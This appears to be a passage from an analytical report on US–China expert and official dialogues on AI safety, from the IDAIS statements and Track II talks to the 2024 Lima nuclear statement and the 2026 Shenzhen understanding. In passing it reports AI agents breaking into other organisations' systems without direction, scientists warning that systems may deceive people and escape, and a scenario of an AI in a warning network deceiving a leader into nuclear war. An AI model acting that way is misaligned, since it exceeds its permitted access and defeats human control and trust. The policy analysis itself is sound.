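Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the 2025 World AI Conference, treats the Shanghai wording as a sign of greater urgency, because the earlier statements had described the risks as largely in the future. The scientists said in Shanghai that some systems had undermined safety measures and that more advanced ones might deceive people and escape, but they did not claim that any system had escaped.

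In London the group turned to a different danger, attacks carried out with AI. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the English and Chinese texts in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories asked states, and the United States and China in particular, to recognise a "common threat" from criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. They expected that within a year people with very few resources would gain some of a state's hacking abilities. They mentioned loss of control only at the end, as a later danger, and said the trouble with cyberattacks should serve as a warning of it.

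This brought the scientists close to the narrower agenda that Singer and Bessent prefer. They had good reason to put cyberattacks first, because frontier models could by then find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They may also have thought that governments would listen more readily to a warning about terrorists. The timing was unfortunate for anyone who wanted them to keep stressing loss of control, because three months later OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems without a criminal directing them. The Beijing red line covered only attacks that cause serious losses, so it is debatable whether the agents crossed it, but they had shown much of the ability it forbids.

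### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy run an older dialogue, mainly about AI in war. It grew out of a session at a peace forum that the Tsinghua centre hosted in July 2019, and the first round took place that October. The two teams had met 11 times by January 2025, when several members discussed their work in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). They meet in third countries, though they met online during the pandemic.

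Mostly the same people have taken part throughout. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue while at Brookings, said the teams published nothing for the first few years and made time for dinners and private conversations. Before the early rounds, the teams also exchanged memos on how AI systems can fail. Meserole thought these did more good than almost anything else. As in the stag hunt, a government that believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers has a reason to cut corners too. The memos gave each team written evidence that the other did understand, though they could not show what either country's armed forces were doing.

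Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed war games for the dialogue. A typical scenario involves an accident with an AI-enabled weapon, and Schneider writes it so that nobody can tell whether the weapon is American or Chinese. When the teams meet in person, Americans and Chinese can play on the same side. The two teams have taken turns choosing the scenarios, which showed each what the other feared most.

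The best-known product of the dialogue is a glossary of AI terms, which Brookings and Tsinghua published in August 2024. The teams had found that without shared definitions, neither could be sure what the other thought. They were encouraged that the five main nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult talks. Dong Ting of Tsinghua, who worked on the AI glossary, said that when the group discussed "meaningful human control", it also tried to find out why the two countries understood the phrase differently. The glossary gives diplomats a starting point for asking what Xi meant by "human control" in Shenzhen.

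The dialogue has had less to offer on frontier models. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who chaired the discussion, had the impression that the Chinese team was more sceptical about when, or whether, AGI would arrive. Lu Chuanying, who took part in the war games, did not believe current methods would lead to it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said experts in China argue fiercely about this. Lu still thought safety was a better subject for the two countries than the rules they had tried to agree for cyberspace. Those rules concerned how states behave, which is hard to verify, so each side accused the other of breaking them. Safety is more technical, and nobody wants AI to get out of control.

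R. David Edelman, an American member of the dialogue who used to work on technology policy in the US government, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He meant that both governments worry about what AI could do to their security, and his examples were terrorists with AI-designed weapons, hackers, and the two countries "sleepwalking" into a war. He did not mention runaway systems, so the mutual interest he described is narrower than the one in the shared-threat argument.

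Members of the dialogue make modest claims about its results. Xiao thought it had achieved its original aim of building understanding and trust among the experts themselves, but said tension between the two countries had limited its progress. New American sanctions made meetings harder to hold.

### Thailand, May 2024

Another group of Americans and Chinese had been discussing AI since about 2018. Its members met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the official talks in Geneva. They included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes the group's methods, drawing on Shanahan and an unnamed former senior US official.

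The former official said the Chinese side liked to begin with broad principles, so the group worked through cases to show that principles were not enough. In one case, an imaginary country's weapon kills another country's pilot because the weapon's algorithm malfunctions. The country that owns the weapon says it was an accident, but nobody believes it. The participants concluded that a country would have to do a great deal of work on testing and transparency before such an accident if it wanted anyone to accept its explanation.

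They then tried to write standards for testing military AI and for investigating accidents. Neither country would let the other's investigators examine its weapons, so each would need another way to know that the other had found the fault and would not use the weapon again until it was fixed. An American company whose AI agent broke into a Chinese server would also have trouble convincing China that it had fixed the fault, so this work could be useful for loss of control even though the group had weapons in mind.

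The meetings could be tense. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested that 75 per cent safety would be enough, and asked whether the other 25 per cent would mean "One dead American". The former US official thought it might have been a joke.

The group planned to discuss AI and biological and chemical weapons next. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and CACDA, a Chinese arms control association, have since addressed part of this subject in a joint statement on preventing terrorists and other non-state actors from misusing biotechnology.

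### Senator Sanders's panel

Most Track II meetings are private, but on 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont chaired a discussion at the Capitol that anyone could watch online. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that it lasted about 75 minutes. Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal represented the American side. Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined by video.

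The panel directly discussed the danger of losing control over AI, which diplomats tend to avoid. Sanders compared AI to a runaway train without brakes, and Krueger estimated that laboratories could build superintelligence within five years. Xue said that the world's response to the dangers of AI had been "not very effective", according to Responsible Statecraft. The speakers did not produce a text like the IDAIS statements or the glossary. They were mainly addressing Americans, and Sanders was breaking with the view that AI is a race with China. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) describes that view as shared by Democrats and Republicans.

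Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for including Chinese scientists. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, as Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports. Less than five months later, Bessent was leading the American side in official talks with China on AI.

The panel probably did not prompt Trump and Xi to discuss AI safety, since Sanders told the audience that he was "surprised and delighted" to find it already on the agenda for the summit. Two weeks after the panel, Trump said that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, a remark that Wong mentions straight after describing the event. The panel may have encouraged other politicians to take an interest. Sanders later arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties, due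 on 16 September, with Tegmark and Hinton among the speakers, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

### How an idea could reach a government

Participants can tell officials what they have agreed. The IDAIS scientists met senior Chinese officials after their sessions in Beijing and Shanghai, and the organisers say the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. In July 2025 Hinton also met a vice minister of science and Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, who is a member of the Politburo. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, although the official summaries don't say which risks he and the officials discussed. On the American side, the Thailand group met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. A member told DefenseScoop that former officials can also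 "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues.

Some participants have a role in government policy. Xue chairs an expert committee on AI governance that the science ministry backs, according to Political Bytes (2026). Two signatories of the Shanghai statement worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state-linked think tank that collects safety commitments from Chinese companies. Participants like these could bring an idea into their official work without first persuading a minister.

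Shanghai AI Lab is probably the best example. The Venice signatories, who included two of its researchers, called for "early-warning thresholds" that would show when a model was approaching a red line. Ten months later, the lab and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication, deception, cyberattacks and other dangers, along with a report on tests of 18 models against them. Zhou Bowen, the lab's director, later became chair of the group on AI safety in China's main standards committee for the field. If the red lines ever become a Chinese standard, it will most likely be by this route. But Western AI companies already had similar frameworks, and the lab may have borrowed from them.

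### Whether the experts anticipated Lima

Colin Kahl, who leads the Brookings team in its dialogue with Tsinghua, said in January 2025 that the two sides had agreed on the aim of keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that the team was "proud to say" Biden and Xi had endorsed that aim in Lima two months earlier. He did not say that the presidents got the idea from the dialogue. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation pays for the dialogue, went further and said that the progress in Lima "came from the publication of a common glossary".

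The dialogue took place early enough that it could have influenced the agreement. The teams had discussed AI and nuclear weapons in their earliest scenarios, and the glossary came out three months before the Lima meeting. But the Pentagon had adopted a similar rule for American nuclear weapons in October 2022, when Kahl was its head of policy. The dialogue is therefore not needed to explain why the United States agreed, and Kahl may have brought the idea from the government to the experts. If the dialogue made a difference, it probably did so by helping Chinese officials accept the rule.

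To show that, someone would need evidence from the Chinese side, such as an official who remembered reading the team's memos or a draft that used its wording. The adoption of an unusual idea would also be better evidence than the adoption of a familiar one. Most people would say that a human should decide whether to start a nuclear war, so two governments could easily reach that view separately. If Washington and Beijing adopted the Thailand group's procedure for investigating accidents, coincidence would be a much less plausible explanation.

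The same problem affects most claims about the influence of these meetings. A participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that without Track II, AI would probably not have been among the main results of the Biden–Xi summit in November 2023, because officials had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. That is plausible, but by then ChatGPT had already drawn every government's attention to AI, and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks before. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang said in Shanghai that humans should always control AI, a day after the IDAIS scientists had finished meeting there, but Concordia AI found his main messages very similar to those of his speech the year before. China's ambassador had also told the UN Security Council in 2023, before IDAIS first met, that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse", in a speech that MIRI quotes.

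The dialogues' influence on the incident channel of September 2026 is harder to establish. The Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting between states, and experts from both countries held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination in Shanghai in July 2025. But Bessent proposed the channel after a summer in which American models had broken into other organisations' computers, and those break-ins would have been enough reason to propose it.

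There is also evidence that the experts' ideas did not influence the official talks. In May 2024, two months after officials in Beijing had reportedly welcomed the red lines, the Chinese delegates in Geneva dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. By then the Brookings dialogue had been running for more than four years, yet Hass called the official talks "shambolic", and the experts' private understanding had not helped their governments agree even on an agenda.

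### Who takes part and what they can promise

Critics can say that these meetings mostly bring together people who already agree, and the group is certainly small. In May 2026, Singapore hosted another international exchange on AI safety, which produced *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann 2026). At least eight of the 14 members of its steering committee had signed an IDAIS statement, and another was Meserole, formerly of Brookings. Saad Siddiqui, who led the comparison of American and Chinese documents on AI risk, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS. Because so few people write so many of the statements, each one can't be counted as new evidence that experts agree.

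Governments also have different priorities. The United Nations received more than 1,500 written submissions for its 2026 consultations on AI governance, and Brookings reports that governments were the only group to put help for countries with less AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The objection is weaker against the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, where some members doubt that AGI is coming and still find plenty to discuss. It applies more to IDAIS, but even people who share a fear have to work out what they want governments to do about it, and the five red lines were more specific than anything the two governments had agreed on.

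The Chinese participants may also be unable to speak freely. Many work for state universities or laboratories, and none of the IDAIS statements criticises a government by name. In the Brookings discussion, an American journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI differed, and at first nobody answered. Schneider then said that the United States had published its policies while the group was still waiting for China to do the same. The former official in the Thailand group assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect intelligence on the Americans, but did not mind because that person's reports would get the American arguments to Beijing faster.

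Scholars with official connections are more useful than independent ones for finding out what China's leaders might accept, because they know what they are allowed to say. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) publicised the Sanders panel, so a leading state university evidently saw no danger in telling the world that two Chinese scholars had warned of human extinction. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with Pugwash, the scientists' conference that won the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. There, during the Cold War, Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons with Soviet colleagues who could not speak freely either. But because Chinese scholars are constrained in what they can say, when one signs a statement on loss of control, Americans learn that Beijing tolerates the view, and much less about whether Beijing shares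 it.

The dialogues produce no binding commitments, which is partly deliberate. Edelman said governments have "total deniability" about what Track II meetings produce, so they can take up the useful ideas and ignore the rest. He also said officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of dialogue or a fifty-page study, so they depend on outsiders to do some of their thinking.

Deniability helps less with companies, which build the systems the red lines cover. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and two months later his company signed the safety commitments at the Seoul summit, as did many companies that had sent nobody to Beijing. Employees of Anthropic, ByteDance and StepFun have also signed IDAIS statements, but a researcher's signature does not oblige an employer to spend a third of its research budget on safety. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind,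 DeepSeek or Alibaba is on the signatory lists for the first four statements.

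## What the 2024 statement on nuclear launch decisions shows

People who want to show that Washington and Beijing can agree about a danger from AI usually cite the one-sentence Lima statement of 16 November 2024. According to the White House readout of their meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed a "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The sentence does not mention AI, but it comes between two that do. The one before it is about the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and the one after it is about the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Jake Sullivan confirmed the link to AI when he briefed reporters in Lima, calling the sentence a statement about "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine".

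The sentence on AI safety is more relevant to loss of control, since "the risks of AI systems" surely include a system that nobody can shut down. But the sentence is so general that either government could satisfy it by holding a conference.

China's own summary of the meeting repeated the point about nuclear weapons. The two accounts differed on much else. In the American one, Biden condemned the sending of North Korean troops to Russia and complained about Chinese trade practices and cyberattacks. The Chinese one gave prominence to four "red lines" that Washington must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system and its right to develop. The two governments disagreed so much that they almost certainly negotiated the point they both published. A reporter told Sullivan that they obviously had, and he did not dispute it.

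### From Woodside to Lima

The presidents might have agreed on this a year earlier. Before they met at Woodside in November 2023, press reports suggested they would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. The meeting ended without a concrete agreement on AI (CNAS, 2024). The two sides promised a working group instead, and by the following April they had made little progress even in deciding what it would do.

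American officials kept asking China to commit to human control of nuclear weapons. In early May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, said publicly that the United States, Britain and France had made that commitment, and invited China and Russia to make a similar statement. The Geneva talks on AI later that month went badly. In July, China suspended its separate arms control talks with the United States to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan.

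In September 2024, South Korea hosted a summit on military AI in Seoul. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the summit's non-binding "blueprint for action". China sent representatives but did not endorse it. In Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan of this refusal, describing the Seoul text as a deal that "said no AI use in nuclear launches", and asked whether Beijing had changed its position.

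The change was probably less sharp than that description makes it look. The Seoul text dealt with military AI in general, so China could have disliked something else in it, or not wanted to join a text that American allies had done much to shape. China had endorsed a looser document at the first summit of the series, in The Hague in 2023.

Sullivan would not explain what had happened in between. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside", he said, according to the White House transcript. "We had this agreement today." He told reporters to ask the Chinese side about its decisions. Beijing may have wanted to settle something with Biden before Trump took office, or it may have found it easier to give such an assurance to one American president than to sign a document with 60 countries.

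### What the sentence covers

The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the steps leading up to it. Armed forces could use AI to watch for incoming missiles, sort intelligence reports or draw up a list of targets without violating the statement.

The Pentagon's October 2022 rule is broader than the Lima statement. It requires a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The Lima statement has no equivalent of "informing".

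Neither president defined human control, so their statement doesn't settle whether a launch order given in advance would count. Suppose a leader who fears a surprise attack orders a computer to launch every missile if the capital is destroyed. The leader could say that a human made the decision in advance. Most people would reply that the computer would be deciding whether the capital had been destroyed, which is the only decision left by then.

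Verification would be very hard. Nuclear powers guard their launch procedures as closely as anything they have. An inspector who saw an officer at every console in a Chinese command post would still not know what the software did when the officers left, and technicians could change the software the next day.

The statement has no legal force either. It is a sentence in two governments' accounts of a conversation, and a new president could drop it without withdrawing from a treaty. When a reporter asked whether Trump would carry it out, Sullivan said he had no assurances. The following month, Congress gave a similar principle more weight in the United States, through a policy that does not depend on China. The annual defence act declared that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

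### A human decides on a false warning

Suppose the United States uses an AI system to watch for missile launches during a crisis over Taiwan. China sends several rockets into orbit within a few minutes to replace satellites it has lost. The system's developers had no real nuclear missile attack to train it on, so they used mostly simulated ones, and several rockets rising together look very much like those simulations. The system reports an attack with 97 per cent confidence.

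A second system summarises intelligence for the president. It reads the first system's report, finds some unusual Chinese radio traffic and describes it as consistent with an attack. The officers on duty now see two systems in agreement, although the second has largely repeated the first. A third program calculates that the attack will destroy the American missiles in their silos in 20 minutes, and ranks launching them as the first option.

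Suppose a president has about six minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The president asks whether the warning system is reliable, a general truthfully answers that it has passed every test, and the president orders the launch.

The United States has kept to the Lima statement, because a human being made the decision and was free to refuse. But everything the president knew about the attack came from machines, and there was no time to find out that the machines were wrong.

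The confidence figure also misled everyone. Suppose the system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, while a real attack comes on one day in a million. Over a million days, it will raise about 100 false alarms and, if it works, one true alarm. Any single alarm is then about 99 per cent likely to be false. A crisis makes a real attack more likely, but even if it becomes a hundred times more likely, an alarm is still as likely to be false as true. To judge the alarm, the president needed to know how rare attacks are and how well the system had done in its tests, but the screen showed neither.

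Something similar happened on 26 September 1983 without any AI. A Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the Americans would start a nuclear war with so few, and reported a malfunction.

Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether a warning was real, and he had no authority to launch anything. China or the United States could give that job to an AI system without breaking the Lima statement, because a leader would still make the final decision.

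This gap also matters for loss of control. An AI system that had got into a warning network could cause a nuclear war without the power to launch missiles, by convincing a human that an attack had begun.

### Whether it is a precedent

Sullivan made fairly modest claims for the agreement. He told the reporters that "you need to start somewhere", and that human control over nuclear weapons was a straightforward principle on which the two countries could build. The danger he described was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. He saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI.

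Critics can use his answer to argue that if neither government was about to let a machine launch its missiles, each gave up something it did not want. Leaders rarely want to share control of nuclear weapons with their own generals, let alone with software. In the invented example of two states choosing between care and racing, this is the case where care is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states would have followed the rule even if they had never met.

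The critics are right that the statement required almost no military sacrifice. But Beijing did not make it at Woodside, or when Dean asked for it in May 2024, so something else held China back for at least a year. The most likely obstacle was suspicion of American arms control proposals, which had already led China to avoid or suspend talks on nuclear weapons. In Lima, Xi accepted a rule the Americans had been asking for, on a subject his government disliked discussing with them. His acceptance deserves some credit because Chinese officials also cite suspicion of American motives as one of their main reasons for avoiding commitments on AI safety.

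The Lima statement is still weak evidence about how the two governments would handle loss of control. Companies in both countries want AI systems that can do more with less supervision because customers will pay for them, whereas no company profits from letting AI launch nuclear weapons. The two governments could easily issue a similar statement about frontier models, affirming that people must always be able to shut down an AI system, but every laboratory would agree to it without having to change anything.

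The Lima statement provides almost no evidence of whether Washington or Beijing would accept a promise that slowed its own AI companies, because neither had to accept a delay or give up an advantage in 2024. Such a promise might forbid a company to use a powerful new model, even internally, until outside experts had confirmed that it could be shut down, which might delay the company by months.

The Lima statement is a rule about what a government may choose to delegate to a machine, and a government can follow the rule by choosing not to delegate. Loss of control can happen without any such choice, through a mistake in training or a weakness in a company's security. To prevent that, a government needs working technical methods as well as good intentions.

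The best reply to the critics is that the promise could become harder to keep. As missiles get faster and AI gets better at reading radar and satellite data, a general may argue that requiring a human decision only slows the response. A leader who agreed would have to abandon a principle that two presidents had affirmed in public. It makes sense to forbid a practice before budgets and careers depend on it. It is already partly too late to do this for frontier AI, since the leading companies use their models to help build the next ones.

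Sullivan called the statement "the start of something that we hope can be carried forward", but Biden left office nine weeks later, and the two governments did not agree on a new dialogue until May 2026, 18 months after the statement. There is little sign that the statement made that agreement easier or quicker to reach, as a useful precedent would have.

Lonergan thinks the Chinese account of the September 2026 summit, which affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control", echoes the 2024 Lima statement. The wording is similar, but it became vaguer because the 2024 statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and the 2026 account applied it to AI as a whole.

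### Extending the rule to warnings and accidents

Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* helps place the Lima statement among the measures the two governments could take on military AI. It separates those that make a crisis less likely from those that limit the harm once one has begun. The first group includes mutual statements, binding agreements and confidence-building measures, which can address either faults in the technology or the ways people use it.

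Under this scheme, the Lima statement is mutual and covers a single use of AI. It does not address faults in the technology, such as the poor training of the warning system in the example, or give either side steps to follow after a false alarm.

The two governments could extend the 2024 statement to cover warnings of an attack. They might promise that no leader will be asked to launch based on an AI system's warning alone, and that at least one trained person will first look at the raw data from a separate sensor. Neither government could easily verify that the other was keeping this promise, but each would have the same selfish reason to keep it. The check would, however, use up one or two of the president's six minutes to decide.

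Advance notice of rocket launches would have helped even more, because the general could have told the president that China had announced several launches for that night. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed in 1971 to notify each other of certain missile launches. China was willing to give the United States such notice at least once, in September 2024, before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific. This was two weeks after the Seoul summit, and China accepted the Lima statement that same autumn.

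Such arrangements need people to run them, and the Lima statement names nobody. Sun Chenghao's suggestions for handling AI incidents, such as deciding which departments are responsible, could help settle who does. If Washington and Beijing applied them to nuclear warning, an American officer who noticed something odd would know which Chinese office to call, and the two sides would already have agreed that a warning-system fault justified a call. His suggestions would probably improve safety more than a longer list of decisions reserved for humans.

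CNAS (2026) calls military AI "the most tractable issue" the two governments could discuss, because both want strategic stability and want to avoid accidental escalation. At best, it argues, talks could keep AI from setting off a crisis and help leaders stop one from getting worse. This is a good case for extending the Lima statement within the armed forces. It does not follow that the same diplomats could move on to commercial laboratories, where different people are in charge and the most worrying accidents of 2026 took place.

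### The Shenzhen understanding

In November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. This sounded much broader than the 2024 Lima statement, and Bessent counted it among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

In the interview, as quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent described the rule in different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but in the same sentence he said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A little later, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

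A rule requiring human involvement in "any" military decision a machine makes would be much broader than one covering only "major" operations. Both navies have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would often be too slow. The broader rule could prohibit these guns. The narrower rule would allow them, along with most of the drones and software that either country is likely to build, so it is much more plausible. But someone has to decide what counts as major. A drone sinking a patrol boat is a small operation, but the other side might treat it as the beginning of a war.

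The Chinese government's account does not confirm either version. Xinhua reported on the evening of the meeting that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but it presented the call for human control of AI as Xi's own appeal. The report does not mention military operations.

Trump gave a third version in Washington on the day of Bessent's interview. According to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026), he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to develop joint guardrails for AI. Trump described future work, whereas Bessent described a rule the presidents had already accepted. Both could be right if the presidents agreed on a principle and left the details for later. But Trump had also talked about possibly working together on guardrails in May, and six months later the two countries had evidently not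 produced any.

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | The use of nuclear weapons | Major military operations, or possibly all military decisions by AI |
| What humans must do | Keep control of the decision | Be involved |
| American source | A published readout | Bessent's television interview |
| Chinese source | A summary that repeats the point | An appeal by Xi for human control of AI, with no mention of military operations |

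In 2024 China repeated the much narrower promise about nuclear launch decisions, but two years later it did not mention the rule Bessent described. Bessent did not necessarily invent the rule, since Xi may have nodded when Trump raised the subject, or Chinese officials may have wanted more time before putting anything in writing. China may also have stayed silent because a rule on conventional weapons could restrict what its armed forces might do in a war over Taiwan, where both sides expect to use large numbers of drones.

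China has shown before that it prefers narrow limits on lethal autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on them, it said it was concerned about weapons that have no human control at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, and learn in ways that exceed what people expect. This definition describes a military system out of control well, but almost no existing weapon would meet it, so a country could support a ban on such weapons while continuing with nearly everything it had planned.

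The United States may not have given up much either. A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An official could read the Shenzhen rule, in its narrower form, as describing what the United States was already supposed to do. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which is most plausible if it limits neither country.

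*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that, by 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. A sentence about it in a Chinese readout would be a good start, because it would show that Beijing accepts the rule, and in which version. The defence ministries could then define a major operation and say whether a person who approves a machine's plan without time to read it counts as involved.

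The United States and China would also have to consider Russia, which is not a party to the Lima statement and has a far larger nuclear arsenal than China. According to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026), Trump and Xi also talked with Vladimir Putin for more than an hour on the day they met in Shenzhen, and the three discussed nuclear arms. All three could easily affirm human control of launch decisions. Agreeing on what a human must be able to check before ordering a launch would be harder and more useful.
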